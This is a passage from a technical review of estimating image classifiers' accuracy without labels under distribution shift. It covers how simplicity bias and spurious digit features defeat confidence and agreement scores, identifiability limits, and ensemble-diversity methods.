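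The linear probe does so well because it can only combine features that the network had before training on the digits. The network learned those features from ordinary photographs, so they presumably describe birds and cars better than handwriting. Fine-tuning can build new features, and those that recognise the digit are the easiest to build. Whether the digit is simpler than the photograph therefore depends on the features available, and a frozen network may well find the label easier to predict from the photograph.

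The fine-tuned accuracy of 0.27 does not fit the estimation errors. If a network is right on 26.97% of images, an estimate can be at most 73.03 points too high, but all three scores had larger errors than that. The from-scratch accuracy of 0.11 would fit, and implies estimates of 90% for confidence, 98% for augmentation consistency and 95% for agreement. But the accuracy of the networks trained from scratch fell from 99.5% on the source to 94.4% on the paired target, and it would be surprising if all three scores had tracked that loss to within 0.3 points.

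The most likely explanation is that Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned with different settings in the two experiments. The companion paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001 for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone, but none for the paired images. If they used the same rate for the paired images, the steps in the error-predictor experiment were a hundred times larger. Larger steps can move the weights further from their pretrained values, and could erase photographic features that smaller steps would have preserved.

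An error predictor can overestimate accuracy by no more than the model's true error rate, so the scores alone don't determine how large an overestimate is. For a linear probe that is right on 77% of the randomised target, no score could have been more than 23 points too high. Trivedi and colleagues did not test the scores on linear probes, so it is unclear how close to this limit they would have come. An operator who can choose the training method can still limit the possible overestimate before choosing a score. Doing so lowers accuracy by a few points while the digits still match, to 95% compared with 98% in the last pair of columns.

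Trivedi and colleagues further reduced the reliance on digits by making the linear probe's task harder before fine-tuning. One variant perturbs the network's internal features in the direction that makes its answer most uncertain, another trains the final layer to resist small perturbations, and a third averages several sparse final layers. On the randomised target, these variants were at least 2 points more accurate than the ordinary probe followed by fine-tuning, and at least 20 points more accurate than fine-tuning alone. When they applied the perturbations only during fine-tuning, the gain shrank by as much as 4 points. They argue that a final layer that already relies on digits passes little training signal back to the features that describe photographs.

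### Why confidence did least badly

Confidence had the lowest estimation error on the randomised target at all three correlations. Trivedi and colleagues say little about this, although it reverses the result of their main comparison, in which neither confidence nor augmentation consistently beat model agreement on ordinary shifts.

Confidence has only a modest advantage. At 100% correlation, and assuming the networks tested with each score were equally accurate, 77 more images in every 1,000 fell below the cut-off for confidence than for augmentation consistency, and 57 more than for agreement. An estimate that is 79 points too high is too inaccurate to rely on, even if another score is off by 87. But the three scores ranked in the same order at every correlation, and there is a plausible reason for it.

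Networks that classify images by the digit often retain some information about the photograph. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from scratch on ten-class pairs in which the digit always matched the photograph's class. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's last-layer features, using images with random digits. This classifier could recover the digit about 99% of the time and the photograph's class at most about 45% of the time. The latter is far below the 90% that the same training achieves on photographs alone, but well above the 10% expected by chance.

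Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how much of this information reaches the output. Their classifier has two ResNet-18 networks, one for the digit and one for the photograph, which feed a shared final layer. After training on matching pairs, they replaced the digit's features with the average over all digits, so that only the photograph could distinguish one image from another. The classifier was still right 52% of the time. When they replaced the photograph's features instead, it was right 97% of the time.

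The 52% is not comparable to an accuracy on randomised digits, because an average digit favours no class, whereas a wrong digit pushes the network towards a particular wrong class. The photograph can therefore influence the output and still be overridden whenever the digit indicates a different class. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the imbalance to replication, meaning that a network stores the simple feature many times and the complex one only a few times. In a small network they trained on coloured digits, 26 of the 32 features in the last layer tracked the colour and 4 tracked the shape, even though shape predicted the label better.

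They work this out for a toy case with a simple feature $x_1$ and a complex feature $x_2$, each of which is about $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. If the network holds $d$ copies of $x_1$ and one of $x_2$, the final layer with the widest margin gives every stored feature the same weight, and the output is

$$f(x) = \frac{2}{d+1}\,(d\,x_1 + x_2)$$

An ordinary example with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ has an output of 2. A conflicting example with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ has an output of $2(d-1)/(d+1)$, which is 1.6 for $d = 9$ copies. The sign still follows the simple feature, so the answer is wrong, but the output is a fifth smaller.

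Confidence can reflect this difference. Augmentation consistency and model agreement record only which class comes first, so they miss the difference unless it is large enough to change a prediction. But further training usually scales the outputs up. If it multiplies both by five, they become 10 and 8, which correspond to confidences of 0.99995 and 0.9997. A cut-off between these two values would separate the conflicting examples perfectly, but one slightly below them would miss them all. The second case is likely to be more common, because source images vary in how clearly the digit is written. This would explain why confidence did best but was still 79 points off.

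On ordinary shifts, the networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. One network may classify a blurred photograph as a cat and another as a deer, so agreement falls where accuracy falls. On the paired digits, the networks make the same mistakes, so using several of them no longer has an advantage.

### How far the result carries

Model agreement's error of 0.1019 at 99% correlation does not fit the pattern of good estimates on the paired target. At 100% correlation, its error was 0.0007. If these networks were about as accurate on that target as the fine-tuned ones in the companion paper, which reached 99%, the estimate must have been about 10 points too low, since it could not exceed 100%. With only three seeds, one bad run could be responsible, because one error of 0.30 and two near zero average to 0.10. Agreement is also prone to such errors under a threshold predictor. When nearly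 all source images have unanimous answers, the cut-off may require unanimity, and one poorly trained network can then disqualify many images that the model got right.

Three runs are too few to settle small differences, such as the two points between augmentation consistency and agreement at 100% correlation, but they are enough for the main result. With an average error of 0.87, the score cannot have worked well in any run.

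The size of the main result owes much to the design of the target. Let $r$ be the share of conflicting images in the target and $u$ the share of those images that score above the cut-off. For a network that uses only the digit, and whose correct answers nearly all score above the cut-off,

$$\text{estimate} - \text{true accuracy} \approx r\,u$$

Random pairing among ten classes makes $r$ about 0.9, so if $u$ is 0.97, the estimate is 87 points too high. If only one target image in ten conflicted, the same network and score would produce an overestimate of about 10 points. The value $u$ describes the score itself, and it would be just as bad in a mild shift, where an operator would find the failure harder to spot.

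The data are artificial in ways that probably exaggerate $u$. A digit sits in its own part of the image, is almost always legible and, at 100% correlation, always predicts the label during training. Backgrounds and camera settings are seldom such reliable predictors. Other experiments support the account of how the networks behave on such images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained on perfectly matched two-class pairs relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst combination of digit and photograph. Tsoy and Konstantinov still found simplicity bias after breaking the perfect match in the training data. Neither experiment tested an error predictor, but Yu and colleagues later found that error predictors also performed poorly outside artificial pairings, on datasets with strong spurious correlations.

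Using a single mechanism makes the comparison between scores fair, but it also narrows the conclusion. A threshold predictor counts how many images fall below a cut-off and ignores how far below it they fall. If confidence drops slightly on nearly every conflicting image, a mechanism based on the average drop could register the change where the cut-off does not. It would have to convert a drop of perhaps one or two points in confidence into a loss of 90 points in accuracy. On a different target, the same small drop might come only from slightly blurred photographs, so the conversion would require labelled examples of a similar failure.

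## A two-feature model in which confidence still gives the right estimate

In the experiment with digits and photographs, a cut-off on confidence missed most of the mistakes that the digits caused. A year earlier, Garg and colleagues had proved a theorem that seems to conflict with this result. They showed that a cut-off on confidence still gives the right accuracy estimate for a classifier that relies heavily on a spurious feature, even on a target where the spurious correlation has reversed.

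The error predictor is Average Thresholded Confidence, the threshold predictor with confidence as its score. The score can also be the negative entropy, $\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is highest when one class has all the probability. With two classes, both scores rank inputs in the same order, so they give the same estimate. The method outperformed earlier ones on most benchmarks, and the theorem is an attempt to explain why in a problem simple enough to solve.

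### A classifier with two weights

The problem has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input has two features. The invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ always has the same sign as the label, and its size is uniform between $\gamma$ and $c$, where $\gamma > 0$ keeps the classes apart. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. It matches the label with probability $p$ in the source and $p'$ in the target. The classifier is linear:

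$$z = w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}}, \qquad \text{answer} = \text{sign}(z), \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z|}}$$

Confidence rises with the size of $z$, so a cut-off on one is also a cut-off on the other.

A classifier could give $x_{\text{sp}}$ no weight and make no mistakes. Garg and colleagues took the problem from Nagarajan and colleagues, who had shown why training usually gives the spurious feature some weight. A small sample contains few conflicting examples, and these are likely to lie well away from the boundary, so a maximum-margin classifier can use the spurious feature with little penalty. Even with plenty of data, some of the weight remains when training stops after a finite number of steps.

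Suppose the invariant feature has a size between 1 and 5, the weights are $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 3$, and the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of source inputs. (These numbers, and the later variations on them, are illustrative and do not come from Garg and colleagues.) When the two features agree, the size of $z$ is between 4 and 8 and the answer is always right. When they conflict and the label is $+1$, $z = x_{\text{inv}} - 3$, so the answer is wrong whenever $x_{\text{inv}}$ is below 3. This happens in half of the conflicting examples, which make up 10% of source inputs, so the source error is 5%.

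The operator now needs a cut-off that 5% of source inputs fall below. The size of $z$ is uniform between 0 and 2 for conflicting examples and at least 4 for all others, so the cut-off is 1, a confidence of 73%. It divides the conflicting examples into four equal groups:

| Size of the invariant feature | Size of the output | Answer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Wrong | Above the cut-off |
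| 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | Wrong | Below the cut-off |
| 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | Right | Below the cut-off |
| 4 to 5 | 1 to 2 | Right | Above the cut-off |

On conflicting examples, the cut-off counts half of the wrong answers as right and half of the right answers as wrong. These two groups are the same size, so the errors cancel and the estimated number of right answers is correct.

If the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of target inputs, conflicting examples make up the other 90%. The classifier still gets half of these wrong, so the true error is 45%. Half of the conflicting examples also fall below the cut-off, so the estimated error is 45%.

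### Why the cut-off carries over

Let $e$ be the share of conflicting examples that the classifier gets wrong and $q$ the share that fall below the cut-off. If everything below the cut-off is a conflicting example, the operator's rule for choosing it on the source is

$$(1 - p)\,q = (1 - p)\,e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = e$$

On the target, the estimated error is $(1 - p')\,q$ and the true error is $(1 - p')\,e$. These are equal for every $p'$ because changing the correlation changes only the number of conflicting examples.

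The argument holds only if all inputs with agreeing features stay above the cut-off. The output for a wrong answer has size at most $w_{\text{sp}} - w_{\text{inv}}\gamma$, while the output for an input with agreeing features has size at least $w_{\text{sp}} + w_{\text{inv}}\gamma$. Every mistake therefore scores lower than every input whose features agree. As the cut-off rises from zero, enough inputs will fall below it before it reaches those with agreeing features.

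A confidence cut-off estimates accuracy better here than average confidence does. In the example, average confidence on the reversed target is 74%, while the true accuracy is 55%. Subtracting the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy, as Guillory and colleagues do, gives 73%. Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their method followed the true accuracy as the correlation changed, while average confidence, the drop in confidence and the agreement of two models all failed. They attribute these failures to the classifier's poor calibration. However, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that average confidence is unbiased under certain assumptions, and report that the best estimator depends heavily on the case.

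### When the neglected feature leaves no trace

The theorem assumes that $w_{\text{inv}}$ is greater than zero. If it is zero, $z$ is $+3$ or $-3$ for every input, and the confidence is always 95%. Any cut-off therefore has either all or none of the inputs below it. The source error is 10%, so the closest match is a cut-off with none below it. On the reversed target, the estimated error is then zero, but the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

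Relying on a simple feature is therefore not enough to make the estimate inaccurate. The classifier with weights of 1 and 3 relies on the spurious feature so much that it loses 40 points of accuracy when the correlation reverses, and the estimate falls by the same amount. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the neglected feature still affects the score.

In this model, even a very small effect on confidence is enough to give the right estimate. With $w_{\text{inv}} = 0.01$, the classifier gets every conflicting example wrong. The outputs for these examples have absolute values of 2.95 to 2.99, and those for the others have absolute values of 3.01 to 3.05. A cut-off at 3 separates the two groups, although the gap between them is only about a tenth of a percentage point in confidence. The estimated error on the reversed target is 90%, which is correct.

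Such a small difference in output separates conflicting examples from the others only because the spurious feature always has exactly the same strength. Real digits vary in legibility, so suppose instead that the strength of $x_{\text{sp}}$ varies uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1. The outputs then spread over a range of about 0.6, much larger than the average difference of 0.06 between conflicting and other examples. The cut-off that 10% of source inputs fall below is now about 2.78, and only 19% of conflicting examples fall below it. The estimated error on the reversed target is 18%, while the true error is still 90%, so the estimate overstates accuracy by 72 percentage points. Something similar may have happened to confidence in the digit experiment.

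The theorem also requires conflicting examples in the source. All of the classifier's source errors are on these examples, so they alone determine the cut-off. If the spurious feature matches the label in every source input, the classifier with weights of 1 and 3 makes no source errors, and any cut-off from 0 to 4 correctly gives a source error of zero. On the reversed target, a cut-off at 0 gives an estimated error of zero and any cut-off from 2 to 4 gives 90%, while the true error is 45%. The weight on the invariant feature clearly affects the scores, but the operator has no way to interpret the effect.

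Near-perfect correlations are almost as troublesome. With $n$ labelled source examples, and provided $n$ is at least $2\log(4/\delta)/(1-p)^2$, the theorem guarantees with probability $1 - \delta$ that

$$\left|\text{estimated error} - \text{true error}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n\,(1 - p)}}$$

for a classifier with a positive weight on the spurious feature. To guarantee an estimate within 5 points with 95% probability, the operator needs about 20,000 labelled source examples at 90% correlation and about 200,000 at 99%. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but the tenfold increase reflects a real scarcity of conflicting examples.

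A positive $w_{\text{inv}}$ is likely in the toy problem because both features are simple in Shah and colleagues' sense, meaning that one cut suffices for each. A linear classifier can use the invariant feature by raising a single weight. When the neglected feature needs several cuts, trained neural networks can become almost completely invariant to it, as the slab experiments showed, and the theorem no longer guarantees the estimate.

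### When the neglected feature itself changes

Suppose that the correlation changes as before and the invariant feature also gets weaker, so that its size in the target lies between 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 5. In photographs, the animals might be smaller or partly hidden. In conflicting examples, the spurious feature now always outweighs the invariant one, so the classifier is always wrong. But the size of the output is still uniform between 0 and 2, so half of these examples still fall below the cut-off. The estimated error among conflicting examples is therefore 50%, when the true error is 100%.

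If the invariant feature gets stronger instead, with a size between 3 and 5, the classifier gets every conflicting example right. Its outputs on these examples are again uniform between 0 and 2 in size, and the estimate is still 50%. So the distribution of scores can be the same whether the error among the conflicting examples is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Garg and colleagues point out that a shrinking range leads to an overestimate. More generally, they expect the method to work if the shift preserves the balance between wrong answers above the cut-off and right answers below it, which an operator without labels cannot check. The digit experiment may have disturbed both features, since its randomised target also used new photographs.

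### What unlabelled data can determine

These variations produce similar scores from different inputs, so an operator who could read off $x_{\text{inv}}$ would see that its range had shrunk. Garg and colleagues' identifiability result concerns a harder case, in which even complete knowledge of the inputs is not enough to determine accuracy.

They suppose that the operator knows the source distribution $p_s(x, y)$ and the target inputs $p_t(x)$ exactly. Their Proposition 1 states that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. If only one is possible, the operator can use it to compute the accuracy. Now suppose that two different labellings, A and B, both fit. A classifier can answer 0 on the inputs where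 A makes the label 1 more likely than B does, and 1 on all other inputs. Its error is then higher under A than under B, and the operator cannot tell from the data which error is the true one.

The corollary is that no error predictor works for every kind of shift. A small example, with invented figures, uses a clinic whose classifier reports "ill" for every patient with a cough. In the source, half the patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones cough. The classifier is wrong for 20% of patients. In the target, 84% of patients cough. There are at least two explanations:

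- A new referral rule sends more coughing patients to the clinic, and each is as likely to be ill as a coughing patient was before. The error is then 23%. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The illness has become more common, and ill and healthy patients each cough as often as they used to. Then 90% of the patients are ill, and the error is 12%. This is label shift.

The unlabelled data are identical, so any error predictor gives the same estimate in both situations, and must be wrong in at least one.

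Leest and colleagues measured how much choosing the wrong explanation for a change in the data affects the error of performance estimates. They trained a classifier to predict which customers of a music service would cancel, then simulated a fall in customer activity, a failed database join that set activity to zero for half the customers, and both together. One estimator, importance weighting, gives more weight to labelled customers whose features have become more common, and assumes that the same features still imply the same risk. The other, optimal transport, pairs each current customer with a labelled one and keeps the old label, which assumes that the recorded features changed but the customers did not. The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for the rarer class that runs from 0 to 1.

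| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was good where its assumption held, and otherwise worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this for a related task, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels, using a cut-off for each class to decide which to include. They construct two targets with the same observable data that need different cut-offs. A rule that is safe for both must return needlessly large sets for one. To place the cut-offs within $\varepsilon$ of their correct values, an operator needs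 a number of labels per class that grows as $\log K / \varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or other restrictions.

### What identifiability implies about simplicity bias

Proposition 1 is about information, and would hold even if networks had no simplicity bias. A network that used every feature perfectly in the source would still be impossible to assess if the meaning of those features could change arbitrarily.

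Conversely, an estimate can fail even when the accuracy is identifiable. The classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} = 0$ gets every conflicting example wrong, and the source contains labelled examples of this kind. If the operator assumes covariate shift and sees that conflicting inputs make up 90% of the target instead of 10%, reweighting the labelled examples by input gives the correct error of 90%. Reweighting them by confidence score would not help, because all inputs have the same score, so the score does not distinguish conflicting examples from the rest. With photographs, however, an operator cannot count the conflicting examples without already suspecting which feature is spurious.

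With 100% correlation, the source data lack the information needed to estimate the target error. No source image shows a bird beside the digit for cars. "The label is what the digit indicates" and "the label is what the photograph shows" both fit every source example, and a network that uses only the digit has a target error of 0% under the first rule and about 90% under the second. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the general point that source data contain no information about labels for inputs outside the source, so no one can estimate from data how far the labelling rule has changed for those inputs. People reject the digit rule because they know what the task is. That knowledge is an additional assumption, and an error predictor needs it to work in this setting.

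In the digit experiment, the labelled source data contain some evidence of how to label conflicting images when the correlation is 95% or 99%, though the change of photographs makes that evidence harder to use. At 100%, the data contain no such evidence, and even a perfect score could not have made up for its absence.

### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Later theory uses weaker assumptions than pure covariate shift or label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the label and a few features to change together, as long as the remaining features keep the same distribution given those. They call this sparse joint shift. For example, cancellations may rise in some American states and fall in others, while customers who cancel in a given state look the same as before. If the remaining features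 differ enough between classes, the unlabelled target inputs determine the label distribution, and hence the accuracy. Their method reweights the source examples so that their inputs resemble the target, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It reduced the estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches, although *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) pointed out inconsistencies in the algorithms.

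A broken spurious correlation fits this description well, because only one feature's relation to the label changes. But the theorem requires that enough features stay unchanged no matter which few shift, and the two-feature problem has too few. The theorem also suits tables of customer data better than photographs, because a photograph's background is not a column that an operator can select.

Another approach uses the proportions of the labels. If a classifier assigns a class to more inputs than belong to it, some of those answers must be wrong. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap between predicted and true proportions as a lower bound on the error. In the Arctic example, the classifier labels every photograph "swan" although 40% show bears, so its error must be at least 40%, which here is the exact error. The true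 proportions are unknown without labels, so Lu and colleagues assume that they are close to those in the source. They also show that using average confidence amounts to comparing the classifier's probabilities with the most favourable possible set of labels, which explains why it tends to underestimate error. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the true error of a five-class detector was generally at or above the bound, while confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the error.

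When the digits are randomised, a network that relies on the digit still predicts each class about equally often. This matches the true proportions, so the lower bound is close to zero even though the error may be 90%. Comparing predicted and true label proportions reveals a spurious feature only if the shift makes one of its values more common.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, test whether a classifier has deteriorated instead of estimating its error. They look for another classifier that does well on the source but disagrees with the deployed one more on the target than on the source. If the labelling rule has not changed, any real deterioration implies that such a classifier exists, since the true rule is one. Finding such a classifier proves deterioration only if the extra disagreement is at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$,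 where $\kappa$ bounds the distance between source and target inputs and $\epsilon$ is the source error. In the two-feature example, reversing the correlation from 90% to 10% gives a distance of 0.8, so the extra disagreement would have to be at least 1.6, but disagreement cannot exceed 1. The guarantee therefore covers only milder shifts. Nguyen and colleagues also describe conditions under which their test rarely detects a real deterioration, however many inputs it uses, unless the operator accepts many false alarms.

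Learning theorists have also studied algorithms that may decline to answer. In the framework of *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either produce a classifier with low target error or report that the distribution has shifted. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a recent bound for a classifier $h$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules:

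$$\text{target error of } h \;\le\; \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\Big(\Pr_{\text{target}}[h \ne f] - \Pr_{\text{source}}[y \ne f]\Big) + \lambda$$

The first term is large if some candidate fits the source well and often disagrees with $h$ on the target. An operator can estimate this term without target labels. The second term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined source and target error of any single candidate. In general no one can estimate it without target labels, so the operator has to make an assumption about it.

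In the two-feature problem, $\lambda$ is zero, because the invariant feature alone classifies everything correctly. For the classifier that uses only the spurious feature, the bound on the reversed target is 90%, which is its true error. The bound is still 80% for the classifier that uses only the invariant feature, even though that classifier never makes a mistake. This is because the spurious rule is also a candidate, and it disagrees with the perfect classifier on 90% of target inputs while getting only 10% of source inputs wrong. With 100% correlation in the source, the bound is 90% for both classifiers.

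## Degraded training data and more varied ensembles

Trivedi and colleagues turned to paired digits because of a puzzling result in their other experiments. On one target, confidence predicted accuracy better for networks trained on damaged data than for networks trained on clean data. They suggested that the damage weakens a network's reliance on simple features. If so, changing how a network is trained could improve an error predictor without changing the score.

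### Ordinary shifts

These experiments used ResNet-18 networks and ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with no digits attached. Trivedi and colleagues set the cut-off on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Augmentation consistency used ten altered copies of each image, and model agreement used ten networks. The targets were CIFAR10.1, a later collection that closely resembles CIFAR-10; STL10, which differs more; and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The table shows the estimation errors.

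| Scoring function | CIFAR10.1 | STL10 | Corruption, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.0117 | 0.1488 | 0.0246 | 0.0476 | 0.0661 |
| Augmentation consistency | 0.0961 | 0.3438 | 0.0942 | 0.1704 | 0.2739 |
| Model agreement | 0.0054 | 0.0420 | 0.0115 | 0.0154 | 0.0519 |

Agreement did best on every target, and using four networks worked nearly as well as using ten. Agreement's error was 4 points on STL10, compared with 85 points on the randomised digits.

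Augmentation consistency did hardly better than assuming that accuracy would stay the same as on the source data. A single network classified 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and 55% of those in STL10, so assuming no change would give an error of 35 points. Augmentation consistency was off by 34 points. On CIFAR10.1, both errors were just under 10 points. Trivedi and colleagues blame the alterations, a random mix of standard image edits that may not resemble the real shifts. Augmentation consistency's failure on randomised digits is therefore weaker evidence about simplicity bias than the failure of agreement, which works well when there are no digits.

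The comparison between agreement and the other two scores is slightly uneven. Trivedi and colleagues list higher true accuracies for agreement (94% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on STL10), apparently because these are the accuracies of the ten networks voting together. But the ensemble lost 34 points between the two datasets, about as many as the single network, so its accuracy was probably no easier to predict.

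### Three kinds of damage

Trivedi and colleagues then damaged the training data in three ways:

- measurement noise, a slight blur and random pixel noise on every image;
- under-sampling, which removed 20% of the cars and 20% of the birds;
- label noise, which gave 5% of the images a random label.

The next table gives the estimation errors. "Varied agreement" is model agreement with an ensemble whose training data contain a further 2% of random labels.

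| Target | Scoring function | Clean data | Measurement noise | Under-sampling | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | Confidence | 0.1488 | 0.1010 | 0.1329 | 0.1802 |
| STL10 | Augmentation consistency | 0.3438 | 0.3028 | 0.3300 | 0.3569 |
| STL10 | Model agreement | 0.0420 | 0.0528 | 0.0451 | 0.0709 |
| STL10 | Varied agreement | 0.0115 | 0.0219 | 0.0236 | 0.0601 |
| CIFAR10.1 | Confidence | 0.0117 | 0.0206 | 0.0207 | 0.0253 |
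| CIFAR10.1 | Augmentation consistency | 0.0961 | 0.1464 | 0.1061 | 0.1190 |
| CIFAR10.1 | Model agreement | 0.0054 | 0.0108 | 0.0130 | 0.0307 |
| CIFAR10.1 | Varied agreement | 0.0179 | 0.0123 | 0.0060 | 0.0153 |

On STL10, measurement noise and under-sampling improved the confidence and augmentation consistency scores, but label noise made them worse. All three kinds of damage made the ordinary agreement score worse. On CIFAR10.1, every kind of damage made all three original scores worse.

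Trivedi and colleagues attribute the improvements to less reliance on simple features, which otherwise produce high but misleading scores. They suggest that damaged training data hides features the networks need for CIFAR10.1, because its images are so close to the original photographs.

### A plainer explanation

Most of the pattern follows from how much accuracy the networks could lose. The table below compares the actual drop in accuracy from CIFAR-10 to STL10 with the drop predicted from confidence, assuming that the confidence-based estimates were too high.

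| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on STL10 | True loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 55% | 35 points | 20 points |
| Measurement noise | 83% | 54% | 29 points | 19 points |
| Under-sampling | 90% | 59% | 31 points | 17 points |
| Label noise | 85% | 47% | 38 points | 20 points |

The confidence-based estimate of the accuracy loss stayed between 17 and 20 points regardless of the training data. The true loss varied at least twice as much, and the estimation error rose and fell with it. With under-sampling, estimated accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, and the error shrank only because the networks had become more accurate on STL10.

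The same rule holds on CIFAR10.1, where each kind of damage increased both the accuracy loss and the errors of confidence and augmentation consistency. It does not hold for agreement on STL10, where measurement noise and under-sampling reduced the ensembles' accuracy loss but raised the estimation error by 1.1 and 0.3 points respectively. These increases are small and could be due to chance.

Simplicity bias might still explain why the networks lost less accuracy. With measurement noise, accuracy fell by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 1 on STL10, so the networks mostly lost features that, like spurious ones, helped only on the source data. Under-sampling is harder to explain this way, because removing some cars and birds would not obviously make a network learn more complex features. The networks with damaged data were also trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 200, which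 may have helped them on STL10.

A general fall in confidence cannot explain the improvement, because if confidence falls equally on source and target, the cut-off falls too and the estimate stays the same. Trivedi and colleagues did not measure which features these networks used, so their explanation is a conjecture.

The digit experiment gives better evidence that weaker reliance on a simple feature helps. On the randomised target, the error of confidence was 0.79 when every training image had a matching digit, 0.25 when 99% did and 0.035 when 95% did. The corresponding errors for agreement were 0.85, 0.51 and 0.13. The last two training sets include images with conflicting digits, which directly counter reliance on the digit in a way that blurred photographs and random labels do not.

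### Random labels as a source of variety

The varied ensemble is meant to make agreement between its networks more informative. Trivedi and colleagues reasoned that a network has to bend its decision boundary to fit a wrongly labelled image, and that different networks will bend theirs differently. When the training data was otherwise clean, the predictor's error on STL10 fell from 0.0420 to 0.0115, and the ensemble's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

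On CIFAR10.1, however, the error tripled from 0.0054 to 0.0179, possibly because random labels lower agreement on all unfamiliar images, including those that the networks classify correctly. This would correct an estimate that was 4 points too high, but would make an already accurate estimate too low. Trivedi and colleagues report only absolute errors, so we cannot check this explanation. The results with damaged data are also mixed. The extra labels roughly halved the error on STL10 with measurement noise and under-sampling. With label noise, they reduced it by only 15%, and the ensemble's accuracy on STL10 dropped from 54% to 46%.

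Oddly, 2% of random labels improved agreement, when 5% had made it worse. Perhaps all ten networks in the label-noise experiment received the same wrong labels and so learned the same mistakes, whereas the 2% added deliberately were different for each network.

Trivedi and colleagues did not test the varied ensemble on the paired digits, where it would probably have little effect. A random label is no more likely to match the photograph than the digit, so training on it does not push a network towards using the photograph. The network can memorise the randomly labelled images and keep using the digit to classify the rest, much as networks did in the slab experiments.

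### Training networks to use different features

Since plain ensembles tend to share the simple feature, several researchers add a term to the training objective that penalises networks for being alike. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare input gradients, which measure how strongly a network's output responds to each part of its input. They train many small classifiers at once and minimise

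$$\sum_i \text{loss}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(x_k)$$

where $g_i$ is a classifier's output, $x_k$ a training example and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The second term is large when two classifiers respond to the same parts of an image. (In practice, the inputs can be features from a shared network.)

They tested this on collages of four pictures, each of which predicted the label in training: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each picture had its own test, in which the other three were random. Of 32 classifiers trained without the penalty, none did better than chance on anything but the handwritten digit. With the penalty, the best of 96 classifiers reached 61.7% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The same architecture can reach 68.7% when only the photograph predicts the label. More classifiers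 still relied on the digits and clothing than on the harder pictures, so a simple count of agreement would give the photographs little weight.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use unlabelled data instead. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first network normally and then a second one that must fit the source labels but disagree with the first on the unlabelled inputs. With two classes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the probabilities that the networks give to one of them, the second network minimises

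$$\text{source loss} + \alpha \cdot \text{average of } -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

The penalty for an input is 3.9 if both networks are 99% sure of the same class, and 0.02 if they are 99% sure of opposite classes. Pagliardini and colleagues prove for a toy problem with two equally predictive features that if the first network uses one feature and the unlabelled data contains the features in new combinations, the second network will learn the other.

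On two-class images that pair a digit with a car or truck, ordinary training gave 50.0% accuracy when the digits were random, while the better of the two D-BAT networks reached 73.3%. Its accuracy fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things not in the target. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if source and unlabelled images are easy to tell apart, the second network can take a shortcut of its own, behaving normally on the source and reversing its answers elsewhere.

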